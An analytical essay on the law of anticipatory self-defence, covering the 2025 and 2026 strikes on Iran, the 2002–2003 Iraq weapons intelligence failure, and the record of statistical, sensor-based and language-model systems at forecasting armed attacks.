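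Schmitt thought the attack failed the traditional test of timing. Under his own test, he thought a lawyer could respectably argue either side. Iran's leaders had threatened Israel for decades, and he argued that a state which makes such threats should bear the risk that others misjudge them. This more or less reverses the burden of proof, which Webster placed on the state using force. Federica D'Alessandra of the International Bar Association takes the older view. She says in the association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that the attacking state must show that the threat is imminent and disclose enough to support its case.

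Schmitt considered diplomacy the weakest part of Israel's claim. American and Iranian negotiators had planned another round of talks for 15 June, two days after the attack. Israel thought the talks were futile, but the American government apparently did not, unless the meeting was a deception.

Nicholas Tsagourias, a British law professor, defended the attack with fewer reservations in *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025), also in Articles of War. He thinks the attack met the imminence requirement even if imminence is judged only by time, and more convincingly if it is judged in context. His reasons are that a nuclear attack would be so large, that Iran and the armed groups it supports have attacked before, and that a country could not be defended after such a strike. He concedes that there is "no scientific method of proving imminence",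 and argues that outsiders should not automatically dismiss a claim because the intelligence behind it is secret. That is reasonable, but outsiders who cannot examine the intelligence cannot confirm the claim either, which makes Bethlehem's "objective" basis hard to distinguish from the government's own assertion.

Tsagourias relied partly on Bethlehem's Principle 8, as did a defence of the attack in the legal journal *JUSTICE*. Egan and Wright had endorsed that principle only for non-state actors. They restricted it because a terrorist group that has already attacked leaves little doubt about its intentions, and often no government is able or willing to arrest its members. A state, by contrast, can negotiate, accept inspectors, and fear retaliation against its territory. Applying the principle's factors to a state may be defensible, but it loosens the imminence requirement further than either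 official announced.

Most of the critics thought Israel's attack on Iran was clearly illegal. Marko Milanovic, quoted in Middle East Eye, called it "almost certainly illegal" on the known facts and said that most international lawyers regard force against a future attack that is not imminent as legally untenable. Adil Haque's *Indefensible* (2025) and *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), published in Articles of War, reach the same conclusion about the attack. An analysis on Völkerrechtsblog explains why the facts were difficult for Israel under either of the main theories of imminence. One theory requires observable preparations at an advanced stage, while the other requires an existing capability and an irrevocable intention to use it. Nobody had shown that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack, and it had no nuclear weapon.

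Defenders also argued that Israel and Iran were already at war. The two had exchanged direct attacks in April and October 2024, and groups that Iran supports had attacked Israel for years. Yoram Dinstein is associated with the view that a state already fighting a war of self-defence may continue until it has crushed the enemy. On that view, Israel would not need to show that any new attack was imminent. Cohen and Shany thought it artificial to separate the direct clashes from the longer war through proxies.

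However, one body of international law governs whether a state may use force, and another governs how it fights. The rules on fighting apply once an "armed conflict" exists, regardless of who started it or whether they had a right to. Schmitt agrees that Israel and Iran were in an armed conflict, but he would still require a new justification for using force when the fighting changes significantly after a lull, as it did when Israel began bombing nuclear sites.

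Casey Biggerstaff, an American military lawyer, offered a better version of the argument in *Operation Rising Lion and the Self-Defense Condition of Immediacy* (2025). Imminence stops a state from acting too early, and a separate condition, immediacy, stops it from acting too late, after an attack is over. If several attacks belong to one campaign, the victim may respond to the campaign as a whole without waiting for the next attack. Israel would then have to show that Iran's attacks formed a campaign and that more attacks, nuclear or not, were reasonably foreseeable.

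Biggerstaff thinks this argument is valid but that reasonable people could reject it. By June 2025, about eight months had passed since Iran's last missile attack on Israel, which is a long pause within a single campaign. His version still depends on a prediction, though an easier one, because "reasonably foreseeable" is a lower standard than "imminent". Two states that trade missiles every few months could each claim to foresee the next round and therefore to have a right to begin it.

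### The American attack of February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel jointly attacked Iran. President Trump cited hostile acts going back to the 1979 hostage crisis and said that Iranian missiles "could soon reach the American homeland". Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) gave the standard legal view that neither a hostile posture nor past provocations entitle a state to use force.

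Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, made a more unusual argument on 2 March. He said the United States had known that Israel was about to attack Iran, had believed that Iran would immediately hit back at American forces, and was "not going to sit there and absorb a blow". Trump contradicted him a few hours later, but Rubio had reportedly told congressional leaders much the same before the attack.

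Eliav Lieblich took the argument apart in *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026), in Just Security. An ordinary claim of anticipatory self-defence involves uncertainty about one actor. Rubio's involved two, because Israel might not have attacked, and Iran might not have responded by attacking Americans. If Iran would have attacked American forces only after an Israeli strike, the two uncertainties multiply:

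*P*(Iran attacks US forces) = *P*(Israel strikes) × *P*(Iran attacks US forces, if Israel strikes)

Two forecasts of 90 percent give a combined probability of 81 percent, and two of 70 percent give 49 percent. Each link is also another point at which someone could have intervened peacefully. Lieblich doubts for this reason alone that the law should recognise such a claim, because there is already so much disagreement about acting on even one layer of uncertainty.

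The more serious problem was America's own role. Lieblich imagines a woman who learns that a second person will shoot her if a third person attacks him. She might conceivably have a right to act first if she has no part in the third person's plan, but if she is helping with it, she can obviously stop helping instead. The United States had planned the attack with Israel for months and was by far its largest arms supplier, so it could have tried to prevent the event that it said would endanger its troops. Because the first probability in the formula depended partly on American decisions, even a perfectly accurate forecast of Iranian retaliation would not have made the American attack necessary.

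On 21 April the State Department published the administration's fullest legal case, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), by its legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein. Rubinstein omits Rubio's argument and states that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He argues that the February attack was the latest round of an armed conflict that had been going on for years, or at least since June 2025. In his view, the ceasefire after the June strikes had only made room for negotiations, which failed. Because the conflict had never ended, he argues, the United States did not need to show again that an attack was imminent, or even that its use of force was necessary and proportionate, although he maintains that it was both.

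Rubinstein relies mainly on Egan's 2016 speech, but Egan was discussing only imminence, and only for armed groups. Egan also made the rule depend on the state having lawfully resorted to force in the first place, which was the point in dispute in this case. Rubinstein extends the rule to states, and to necessity and proportionality. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) cites an American government framework, also from 2016, under which necessity and proportionality continue to limit self-defence during an armed conflict when force could affect the rights of other states.

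The same critique disputes Rubinstein's facts. He wrote that no party had declared an end to hostilities after June 2025. But Trump had announced an "Official END" to the war that month, and in October the State Department listed the war between Iran and Israel among eight that Trump had ended. Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on the United States or Israel after June. The legal threshold for an armed conflict is also very low, as the capture of a single soldier may be enough. If an armed conflict removed the need to justify new attacks, one such capture could leave two states free to bomb each other for years.

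Although Rubinstein sets imminence aside, he still argues about it in a footnote, saying that the last effective opportunity to protect a population from a nuclear attack by Iran, or another "rogue regime", would come "before it obtains a nuclear weapon and the ability to attack with it". Elsewhere he cites Bethlehem for the view that lawyers should take account of a weapon's destructive power and the chance of later opportunities to act. This goes well beyond Schmitt's original test, because the adversary no longer needs the capability to attack, and decades of hostile statements and conduct replace an irrevocable decision.

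The 2026 argument is also close to what Israel argued after bombing the Osirak reactor in 1981, when the United States voted to condemn the strike. The Just Security critique quotes an American statement that there was no evidence Iraq was planning an attack and that military capacity alone could not justify force. In the Security Council, the United States relied on the narrower ground that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The 2026 argument has a problem on that ground too, because Omani mediators said shortly before the February attack that talks would continue the following week.

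### A changed rule, a broken rule or an avoided one?

Other states' reactions varied. The Non-Aligned Movement "categorically" condemned Israel's June 2025 attack as unprovoked, in a statement quoted in *Striking Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, a scholars' open letter on Völkerrechtsblog. After the February 2026 attack, some Western governments responded mildly or with support. Shany and Cohen suggested that this reflected general dissatisfaction with the law and that the law would have to change. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to them, describes a consensus among international lawyers that the attack was aggression. Haque called it a "manifest violation" of the UN Charter, according to Common Dreams (2026).

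The case that the rule has changed is weak for threats from states. People who say the law must change have more or less conceded that it hasn't yet. A government may react mildly or stay quiet because it dislikes Iran or depends on the United States, without accepting a new legal rule. The case is stronger for threats from terrorist groups, since Britain, the United States and Australia have all adopted a flexible version of imminence, but even there Wright said he did not expect every state to agree.

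If the critics are right, Israel and the United States broke the rule, but that would not abolish it. Even Schmitt agrees that Israel's attack failed a strict test of timing. The International Court of Justice reasoned in the 1986 Nicaragua case that a state that breaks a rule but claims to fall within one of its exceptions tends to confirm the rule. Israel and the United States both claimed to be acting defensively, and neither said that states may now attack anyone they fear.

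The official American position on the February 2026 attack is best described as avoiding the imminence requirement. In *You Bet This Is a War of Choice, Just Not America's*, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington advocacy group, was fairly frank about the appeal of this approach. It said that the administration might find it difficult to answer criticism about imminence without releasing classified information, and that an ongoing conflict was a "more compelling" justification. If other governments accept that argument, the imminence requirement could survive on paper but apply only to the first attack between two states, with every later attack counting as a continuation. That would leave very little of the requirement for long-standing rivals, who are the most likely to fight.

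The governments based these official arguments on intelligence reports, hostile leaders' statements, nuclear inspections and past attacks, not on machine forecasts. Some have claimed that software influenced Israel's decision in 2025, but Israel did not offer the software's output as a legal justification. A government could use a machine forecast as evidence of an attack's probability, which is one of Bethlehem's factors, or to try to meet Schmitt's demand for near certainty. A forecast would be of little use to a government that follows Rubinstein, because a state that claims to be at war already does not have to predict an attack.

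## What did the Iraq weapons failure show about predictions used to justify war?

Before they invaded Iraq in March 2003, the American and British governments told their publics that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to get nuclear ones. Iraq turned out to have no significant stockpiles and no active programmes. Official investigators later read the secret files, so the case shows in unusual detail how weak evidence can turn into a confident warning. It is a less direct test of the imminence requirement, because neither government's legal argument depended mainly on the claim that an attack was imminent.

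### The legal case and the public case

Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, relied on UN Security Council resolutions. Resolution 678 had authorised force against Iraq in 1990, after it invaded Kuwait, and Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm in November 2002. The argument was that the 1990 authorisation would revive if Iraq failed to take this opportunity. According to the 2016 report of the Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, Goldsmith advised on 7 March 2003 that there was a "reasonable case" for this argument but that a further resolution would be safer. Six days later he decided that the argument was the "better view". American officials also held that Resolution 1441 made a further resolution unnecessary.

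This theory did not require anyone to show that Iraq was about to attack. That helped the British government, because Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, had received advice in March 2002 that the evidence would not convince the public of an imminent threat.

The theory still depended on facts about weapons. Goldsmith wanted "hard evidence" that Iraq was not complying, and his office asked Prime Minister Tony Blair to confirm that it was in breach. An official replied the next day that this was Blair's "unequivocal view", citing false statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration to the UN and its failure to cooperate. The Inquiry could not establish what evidence Blair had relied on. Iraq's claim to have no banned weapons looked false largely to people who already believed it had them. Lord Butler's committee published its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* in 2004. *Iraq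 Intelligence 'Seriously Flawed'* (Cordon, 2004) reported the committee's finding that the intelligence in March 2002 had been "insufficiently robust" to show a breach.

The public case was much more about the future. Blair told the House of Commons on 18 March 2003 that terrorists might obtain weapons of mass destruction, and called this "a real and present danger" to Britain. The White House had made a similar argument in its 2002 strategy. This was a case for preventive force. The Iraq Inquiry found no basis in the British intelligence assessments for treating Iraq itself as a danger of that kind.

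### The October 2002 Estimate

The American intelligence agencies gave their joint view in a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of assessment they write. Senators asked for it on 9 September 2002, during the debate about military action, and the agencies finished it in about three weeks instead of the usual several months. They had never before written an Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report.

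The table compares the main judgments in the CIA's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion.

| Confidence | What the agencies judged | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| High | Iraq has chemical and biological weapons | No biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones |
| High | Iraq has missiles that exceed the UN's range limit | Correct |
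| Moderate | Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet but will probably have one by 2007 to 2009 | No attempt to rebuild the nuclear weapons programme after 1991 |
| Low | When Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, and whether he would secretly attack the United States or arm al-Qaeda | No significant stockpiles to use or share |

The agencies had the least confidence in the judgments that matter most to imminence. They thought Iraq was, for now, stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States because it did not want to give Washington a stronger reason for war. They expected it to try such attacks if it believed an attack threatening the regime's survival was imminent or unavoidable. The Estimate's closest thing to a forecast of an Iraqi attack was therefore conditional on the threat of an American one.

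The nuclear judgment depended mostly on aluminium tubes. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength alloy tubes. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) concluded that they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and were more likely to be rocket bodies. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Department of Energy about the tubes, and was the only agency to reject the wider conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

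The rocket explanation was right, and the CIA could have learned this. The WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed, found in its 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq that the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The US Army's rocket specialists, who thought this use "highly unlikely", did not know the rocket's dimensions, although the Energy Department had circulated them in August 2001. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

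The agreement among the Estimate's "most agencies" was also weaker than it looked, because each side doubted an important part of the other's evidence. Without the tubes, the CIA and DIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from other evidence, including reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, which the other agencies gave little weight.

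The judgment about biological weapons rested mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile factories. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him but would not let Americans do so. It passed his claims to the DIA, which circulated almost 100 reports in under two years without trying to check whether he was reliable. CIA officers heard that he drank, that his handlers had lost track of him and, in autumn 2002, that a representative of the foreign service feared he was a fabricator. When satellite images showed a wall across the route the mobile factories supposedly took, analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put it up temporarily to fool the satellites.

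In October 2002, largely because of Curveball's reports, the agencies went from judging that Iraq could have biological weapons to judging with high confidence that it had them. The Butler Review distinguishes capability from possession in its list of definitions, where a capability means that a country could produce weapons if required and does not imply that it has produced them. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports as fabricated in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

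### How a reasonable suspicion became near certainty

The analysts had some grounds for their starting assumption. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the past, and its nuclear programme turned out after the 1991 Gulf War to have been far larger than any intelligence service had realised. It then obstructed UN inspectors for years. Even Saddam Hussein's own generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that he had no weapons of mass destruction. The WMD Commission accepted that better analysis would probably not have led the agencies to the truth, but it criticised them for being too sure and not candid enough about what they did not know.

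Analysts had missed a real Iraqi weapons programme in 1991, and in 2002 their strong desire to avoid repeating that mistake pushed them towards the opposite one. They came to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons. In 12 years the American agencies wrote no paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed the weapons. The Iraq Inquiry found that British officials had never examined the possibility either.

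Analysts also built new judgments on old ones without accounting for the doubts about the old ones, a habit the WMD Commission calls "layering". In the chemical case, satellite images showed tanker trucks of a type that Iraq had used for chemical shipments in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were moving chemical weapons, that the army had therefore already received some, and that Iraq must have restarted production within the past year. If each step had an 80 percent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were right, the chance that all three were right was only 51 percent. The first step was wrong. When imagery analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites after the war, they concluded that the trucks had been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

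In the same way, reports about one kind of weapon made analysts more confident about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports about biological weapons changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind was probably hiding the other.

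The treatment of missing evidence was worse. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors showed that the mobile factories were well hidden. But if finding a factory would have made the weapons more likely, failing to find one has to make them less likely, at least slightly. If a search has a 20 percent chance of finding weapons that exist, each failure multiplies the odds that they exist by 0.8. Ten independent failures would lower the probability from 80 percent to about 30 percent. Failures count for less if they share a cause, for example if the Iraqis always knew when the inspectors were coming.

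### One source counted as several

Independence matters even more for reports that seem to confirm a threat. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a country has a weapon, which is odds of 3 to 7. Three reports then arrive saying that it does. Each is the kind of report that would be four times as likely if the weapon existed as if it did not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each independent report multiplies the odds by four:

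new odds = 3/7 × 4 × 4 × 4 ≈ 27.4, or a probability of about 96 percent

If all three reports repeat one person's story, the odds should quadruple only once. If that person would have told the story whether or not it was true, the odds should not change.

| Where the three reports come from | Multiply the odds by | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 64 | 96 percent |
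| One source, repeated | 4 | 63 percent |
| One source who would say it regardless | 1 | 30 percent |

The reports read the same in all three cases. If the question were whether an attack was coming, a government willing to act at 80 percent probability, like the one in Lubell's example, would strike if given the first figure and wait if given the second.

The agencies attributed the claim that Iraq had mobile weapons factories to multiple sources, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and three other people one each. In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice that one of the three was a fabricator, but it failed to withdraw his report, and the National Intelligence Estimate included it. Another of the three took back his story in October 2003.

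Analysts often could not tell whether a series of CIA reports came from the same person, because the reports did not show it. Allied intelligence services also exchanged reports without naming their sources, so several governments could seem to confirm a claim they had all taken from one man. In the president's daily intelligence briefing, a run of short items on one subject also felt like accumulating proof.

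### How the doubts got lost

The Estimate contained caveats, but they were easy to miss. On page 13, after twice stating that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, the agencies admitted that they knew even less about it than they had before the Gulf War. They also described Curveball as "credible", apparently meaning only that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would have taken the word to mean that he was trustworthy.

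The public version removed more of the doubt. The classified text read "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts". The CIA's public paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), changed this to "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts", stating a judgment about missing evidence as a fact about Iraq. It also dropped the next admission, that the agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the missing words throughout.

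At a heated meeting in December 2002, one of the CIA officers who doubted Curveball said that nobody should rely on him. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated, and the analyst prevailed. The head of the division that had heard the fabrication warning at first thought it fairly unimportant because he assumed there must be other sources. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, was meanwhile trying to remove doubtful claims from the speech he would give to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, but nobody told him about the problems with Curveball. One officer later described warning George Tenet, the CIA's director, by telephone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, the officer recalled Tenet answering "yeah, yeah" and saying he was exhausted. Tenet did not remember any such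 warning.

The British government also left out caveats. In the foreword to a public dossier in September 2002, Blair wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Inquiry found that the intelligence had not established this. Blair also called Iraq a serious threat to Britain's national interest. The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war* points out that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, thought Iraq's aims were limited to the regional balance of power and its own internal problems.

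The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) summarises Lord Butler's criticisms, which included too much reliance on questionable human sources and a failure to make the limits of the intelligence clear. Butler also thought the dossier should not have included a prominent claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes, according to RFE/RL (2004). That claim was about capability, but it can sound like one about timing because it gave the time Iraq would supposedly need to deploy the weapons, which has no bearing on whether Iraq was going to attack.

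UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no sign that Iraq had resumed nuclear activities. The Iraq Inquiry thought the inspectors' reports should have prompted a formal review of Britain's judgments about Iraq's weapons, but nobody asked for one.

It is less clear whether politicians pressured the analysts. The WMD Commission found no evidence that they did, and according to the Acronym Institute's summary, Butler found no deliberate distortion by politicians. But the commission also wrote that it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence" (quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*). The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that this left open whether too much pushing by the White House had caused the problem. An Energy Department analyst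 did tell the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. This suggests that a government's plans for war can influence analysts even if nobody gives them an order.

### Would a machine have done better?

Nobody can know how a machine learning system trained on these files would have performed, but the commission describes the files in enough detail for some reasonable guesses.

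A machine forecasting system would probably have made the same mistake about the trucks as the analysts did. In the records from the 1980s and the Gulf War, that type of truck appeared alongside chemical weapons, and such a system learns correlations of this kind. It might also have mistaken extra photographs for extra activity. American satellites took more than twice as many images of suspected weapons sites in 2002 as in 2001, and analysts who did not know this may have read the additional truck sightings as a build-up. A programmer could correct for the increase by counting trucks per photograph, but only if they knew about it, and some sites would have no earlier images to compare.

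A bigger problem is that the intelligence files a model would learn from were skewed. Collectors often looked for evidence to support the prevailing view that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and intelligence officers dismissed several people who said it had none. If the model's developers also used the agencies' past assessments as the correct answers, it would learn to predict what analysts would conclude, and in this case their conclusion was wrong.

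Software could have caught some of the other mistakes. A simple database search could have compared the tubes with Iraq's 1996 declaration. The documents about the supposed uranium deal with Niger were crude forgeries, and one of them referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. A program could have flagged this in seconds, whereas the CIA took months to examine the papers properly. A better database could also have attached the DIA's warning to the known fabricator's report and, if every report had carried a label for its source, counted Curveball as a single source. Double-counting would remain a problem for sources whose identity a foreign service kept secret.

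However, people had already caught several of these errors. The Energy Department was right about the tubes in 2001, and CIA officers doubted Curveball before Powell's speech. A program that flagged the same problems would have helped only if someone in authority had taken its output seriously.

Software might have handled uncertainty better. It can account for the doubt at each step, so that a conclusion requiring three independent inferences, each 80 percent likely, is rated 51 percent likely instead of "high confidence". But a single number can make it even harder to see where a claim came from than the phrase "multiple sources" did. A president who reads "96 percent" in a briefing cannot tell whether the figure rests on the word of three people or one.

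The comparison is limited because the agencies misjudged Iraq's capability, not the timing of an attack. Whether Iraq had weapons was already a fact in 2002, and inspectors could look for them, whereas a forecast that a rival will attack within 30 days concerns a decision the rival may not have made yet. But an army massing at a border leaves far more evidence than a secret laboratory, so a machine forecast of an invasion could have much better data than the Estimate did. Iraq is also a single case that people study because the intelligence was so wrong, so it cannot show how often such warnings are mistaken.

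The American agencies admitted that they had low confidence in their ability to judge when Saddam would use his supposed weapons, which was the question closest to imminence. The two governments went to war without a better answer, and their main legal argument did not require one.

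## How well can machines predict an attack?

By late 2026, the best AI systems could forecast elections, prices and other public events about as accurately as the best human forecasters. That doesn't show they can forecast an attack by one state on another. Such attacks are so rare that nobody has tested this properly, and attackers often try hard to hide their plans.

Three kinds of systems are relevant to predicting an attack. Political scientists build statistical models from records of past violence, armed forces use software to spot unusual activity in sensor data, and AI companies use language models to estimate probabilities from the news.

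### Models built on records of past violence

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) in 2007. Its software read millions of news stories and recorded events by who did what to whom and how hostile it was. Statistical models combined monthly counts of these events with facts about each country that change more slowly, such as its political system, to estimate the chance of a rebellion, an international crisis or one of several other kinds of trouble. Sean O'Brien, who managed the programme, reported in 2010 that its forecasts were more than 80 percent accurate. That figure means little for rare events, because if attacks come in 1 month out of 1,000, a program that always predicts "no attack" is 99.9 percent accurate.

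Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run the best-known public system today, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS). It uses data on past deaths in armed conflict, population, politics, the economy and geography, and combines the results of many models. It forecasts the expected number of deaths in each month, up to three years ahead, for countries and for map squares about 55 kilometres across.

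These forecasts follow recent violence closely. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares a VIEWS forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023 with what happened there. The forecast resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only 7 squares had that many. The paper's own model predicted 8 such squares. This is one example, however, and the paper argues for that model.

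In *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), a model that used only past patterns of violence did nearly as well over 36 months as the full VIEWS system. Given one place that would see violence and one that would not, the model ranked the violent one as riskier about 93 percent of the time. But most of its warnings were false. Its average precision, which is roughly the share of warnings that turn out to be right, averaged over the possible alarm thresholds, was only 0.27.

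Predicting a new attack by one state on another is a different problem, because there may be no recent violence to extrapolate from. Fighting had gone on in eastern Ukraine since 2014, but there was none around Kyiv before Russian troops advanced on it in February 2022.

Standard tests hardly penalise a model for missing such an attack. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests another model against VIEWS, counts conflict deaths between August 2024 and July 2025. About 120,000 of them occurred in six places that were already violent when the period began: Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan, Russia and Mexico. Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 killed roughly a thousand people in Iran, so a model could have missed it completely and still scored well overall.

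### Systems that look for unusual activity

Military warning software usually works with more recent and more detailed data. In July 2021 the US military ran its third Global Information Dominance Experiment. All 11 combatant commands rehearsed a crisis with an unnamed "peer competitor" that threatened supply routes such as the Panama Canal. General Glen VanHerck, who led the experiment, explained the method to reporters in *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021).

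One of VanHerck's examples was a car park at a site that matters to a rival. The software counts the cars over time and learns the usual number. If the count changes by more than a set amount, it raises an alert, and operators point a satellite or another sensor at the site. VanHerck said that this gave commanders days of warning rather than minutes or hours.

Most of the improvement came from processing data that the military already had. VanHerck said that analysts had left about 98 percent of the data from one set of northern radars unexamined, and that the new software could assess all of it. This gain is believable and doesn't depend on a theory of why states go to war. But detecting an unusual number of cars does not give the probability of an attack, because the staff might be working late on an exercise or a budget rather than an invasion.

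The accuracy of the alerts is also hard to judge. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) gives no figures for missed attacks or false alarms, and much of the experiment remains secret. A rehearsed crisis could not have produced a realistic false-alarm rate, because that rate depends on how often the software raises alerts during long periods when nothing happens.

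Raven Sentry has a better record. American intelligence officers used this system in Afghanistan from 2019 until the withdrawal in 2021 to score places, not individual people, for the risk of an insurgent attack. Its inputs included commercial satellite images, news, social media, the weather and records of attacks going back to the Soviet occupation. Colonel Thomas Spahr of the US Army War College reported in 2024 that attacks followed about 70 percent of its strongest warnings, which carried probabilities of 80 to 90 percent. The system therefore somewhat overstated the risk but was still useful, and Spahr judged it about as accurate as human analysts and much faster.

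Insurgents attacked Afghan towns often, so the developers had many cases to learn from, and even a warning issued at random had a fair chance of being right. Neither advantage exists when predicting a war between two states that have been at peace for decades.

### Language models as forecasters

The newest systems can answer almost any question in plain language. One of the best, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, collects articles and discards those that are old or irrelevant. Several language models then each make a forecast, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

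The Forecasting Research Institute runs the main public test, ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, used only questions nobody could yet answer, so no model could have memorised the answers. The models available then did worse than the superforecasters.

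Language models then improved quickly. Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the best models trailed superforecasters by 0.017 in late 2025, and the trend pointed to parity around November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026, earlier than the trend had suggested.

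Live tournaments show a similar change. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that a team of professional forecasters beat the best bots in all four of its quarterly comparisons, the last in mid-2025. About a year later, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The forecaster Robert de Neufville thought in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Although he works with an AI forecasting company, the tournament results support his new view.

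Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises serious objections to the ForecastBench result. It points out that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute that runs ForecastBench also acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time.

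The other objection is that the systems may add little to the information they are given. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and most entrants get the crowd's current estimate in the prompt. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying that estimate. None clearly beat copying after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

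The institute also runs its own plain models, which have no web search, with and without the crowd's estimate. On a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the estimate and 68.1 with it. Copying the estimate would have scored about 71. A government worried about a surprise attack may have no estimate from a well-informed crowd to copy.

None of these scores is specifically about war, and the institute's announcement gives no separate result for geopolitics. ForecastBench does include questions based on ACLED, a project that records political violence around the world, but these typically ask whether a country will see more of some kind of violence than its recent average, which is again about the continuation of a known conflict. Other questions are even less related to war, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes the main benchmarks for including questions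 on chess ratings and podcast rankings.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concluded that AI equals or beats the top humans on traditional forecasting questions. He considers it unknown how much its performance drops on other kinds of questions. His first example is conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. The necessity requirement also raises conditional questions.

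### A test on a real attack: Iran, February 2026

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, came closest to testing language models on a new attack between states. They gave five models news articles from the weeks before the American and Israeli attack on Iran and asked whether the United States was likely to strike Iranian territory. Using news up to 27 February, the day before the strikes, the models gave probabilities between 75 and 90 percent, averaging 81.

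This is a real success, and it would be wrong to dismiss it as a guess. The models pointed out that the American deployment was too large and costly to withdraw easily without a major concession from Iran. But several features of the test make 81 percent less informative than it looks:

- The question had no deadline. A strike in June would have counted as a correct forecast in principle, so the answer does not show that the models expected one within days.
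- The articles contained other people's forecasts. One model's reasoning on a related question relied on a report from 18 February that put the chance of military action at 90 percent.
- Some later news seems to have got into the material. One answer about whether Iran would retaliate mentioned the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, which the paper dates to 3 March.
- The test covered a single crisis, and that crisis ended in war. It cannot show how often the same models would give 81 percent before a crisis that ends peacefully.

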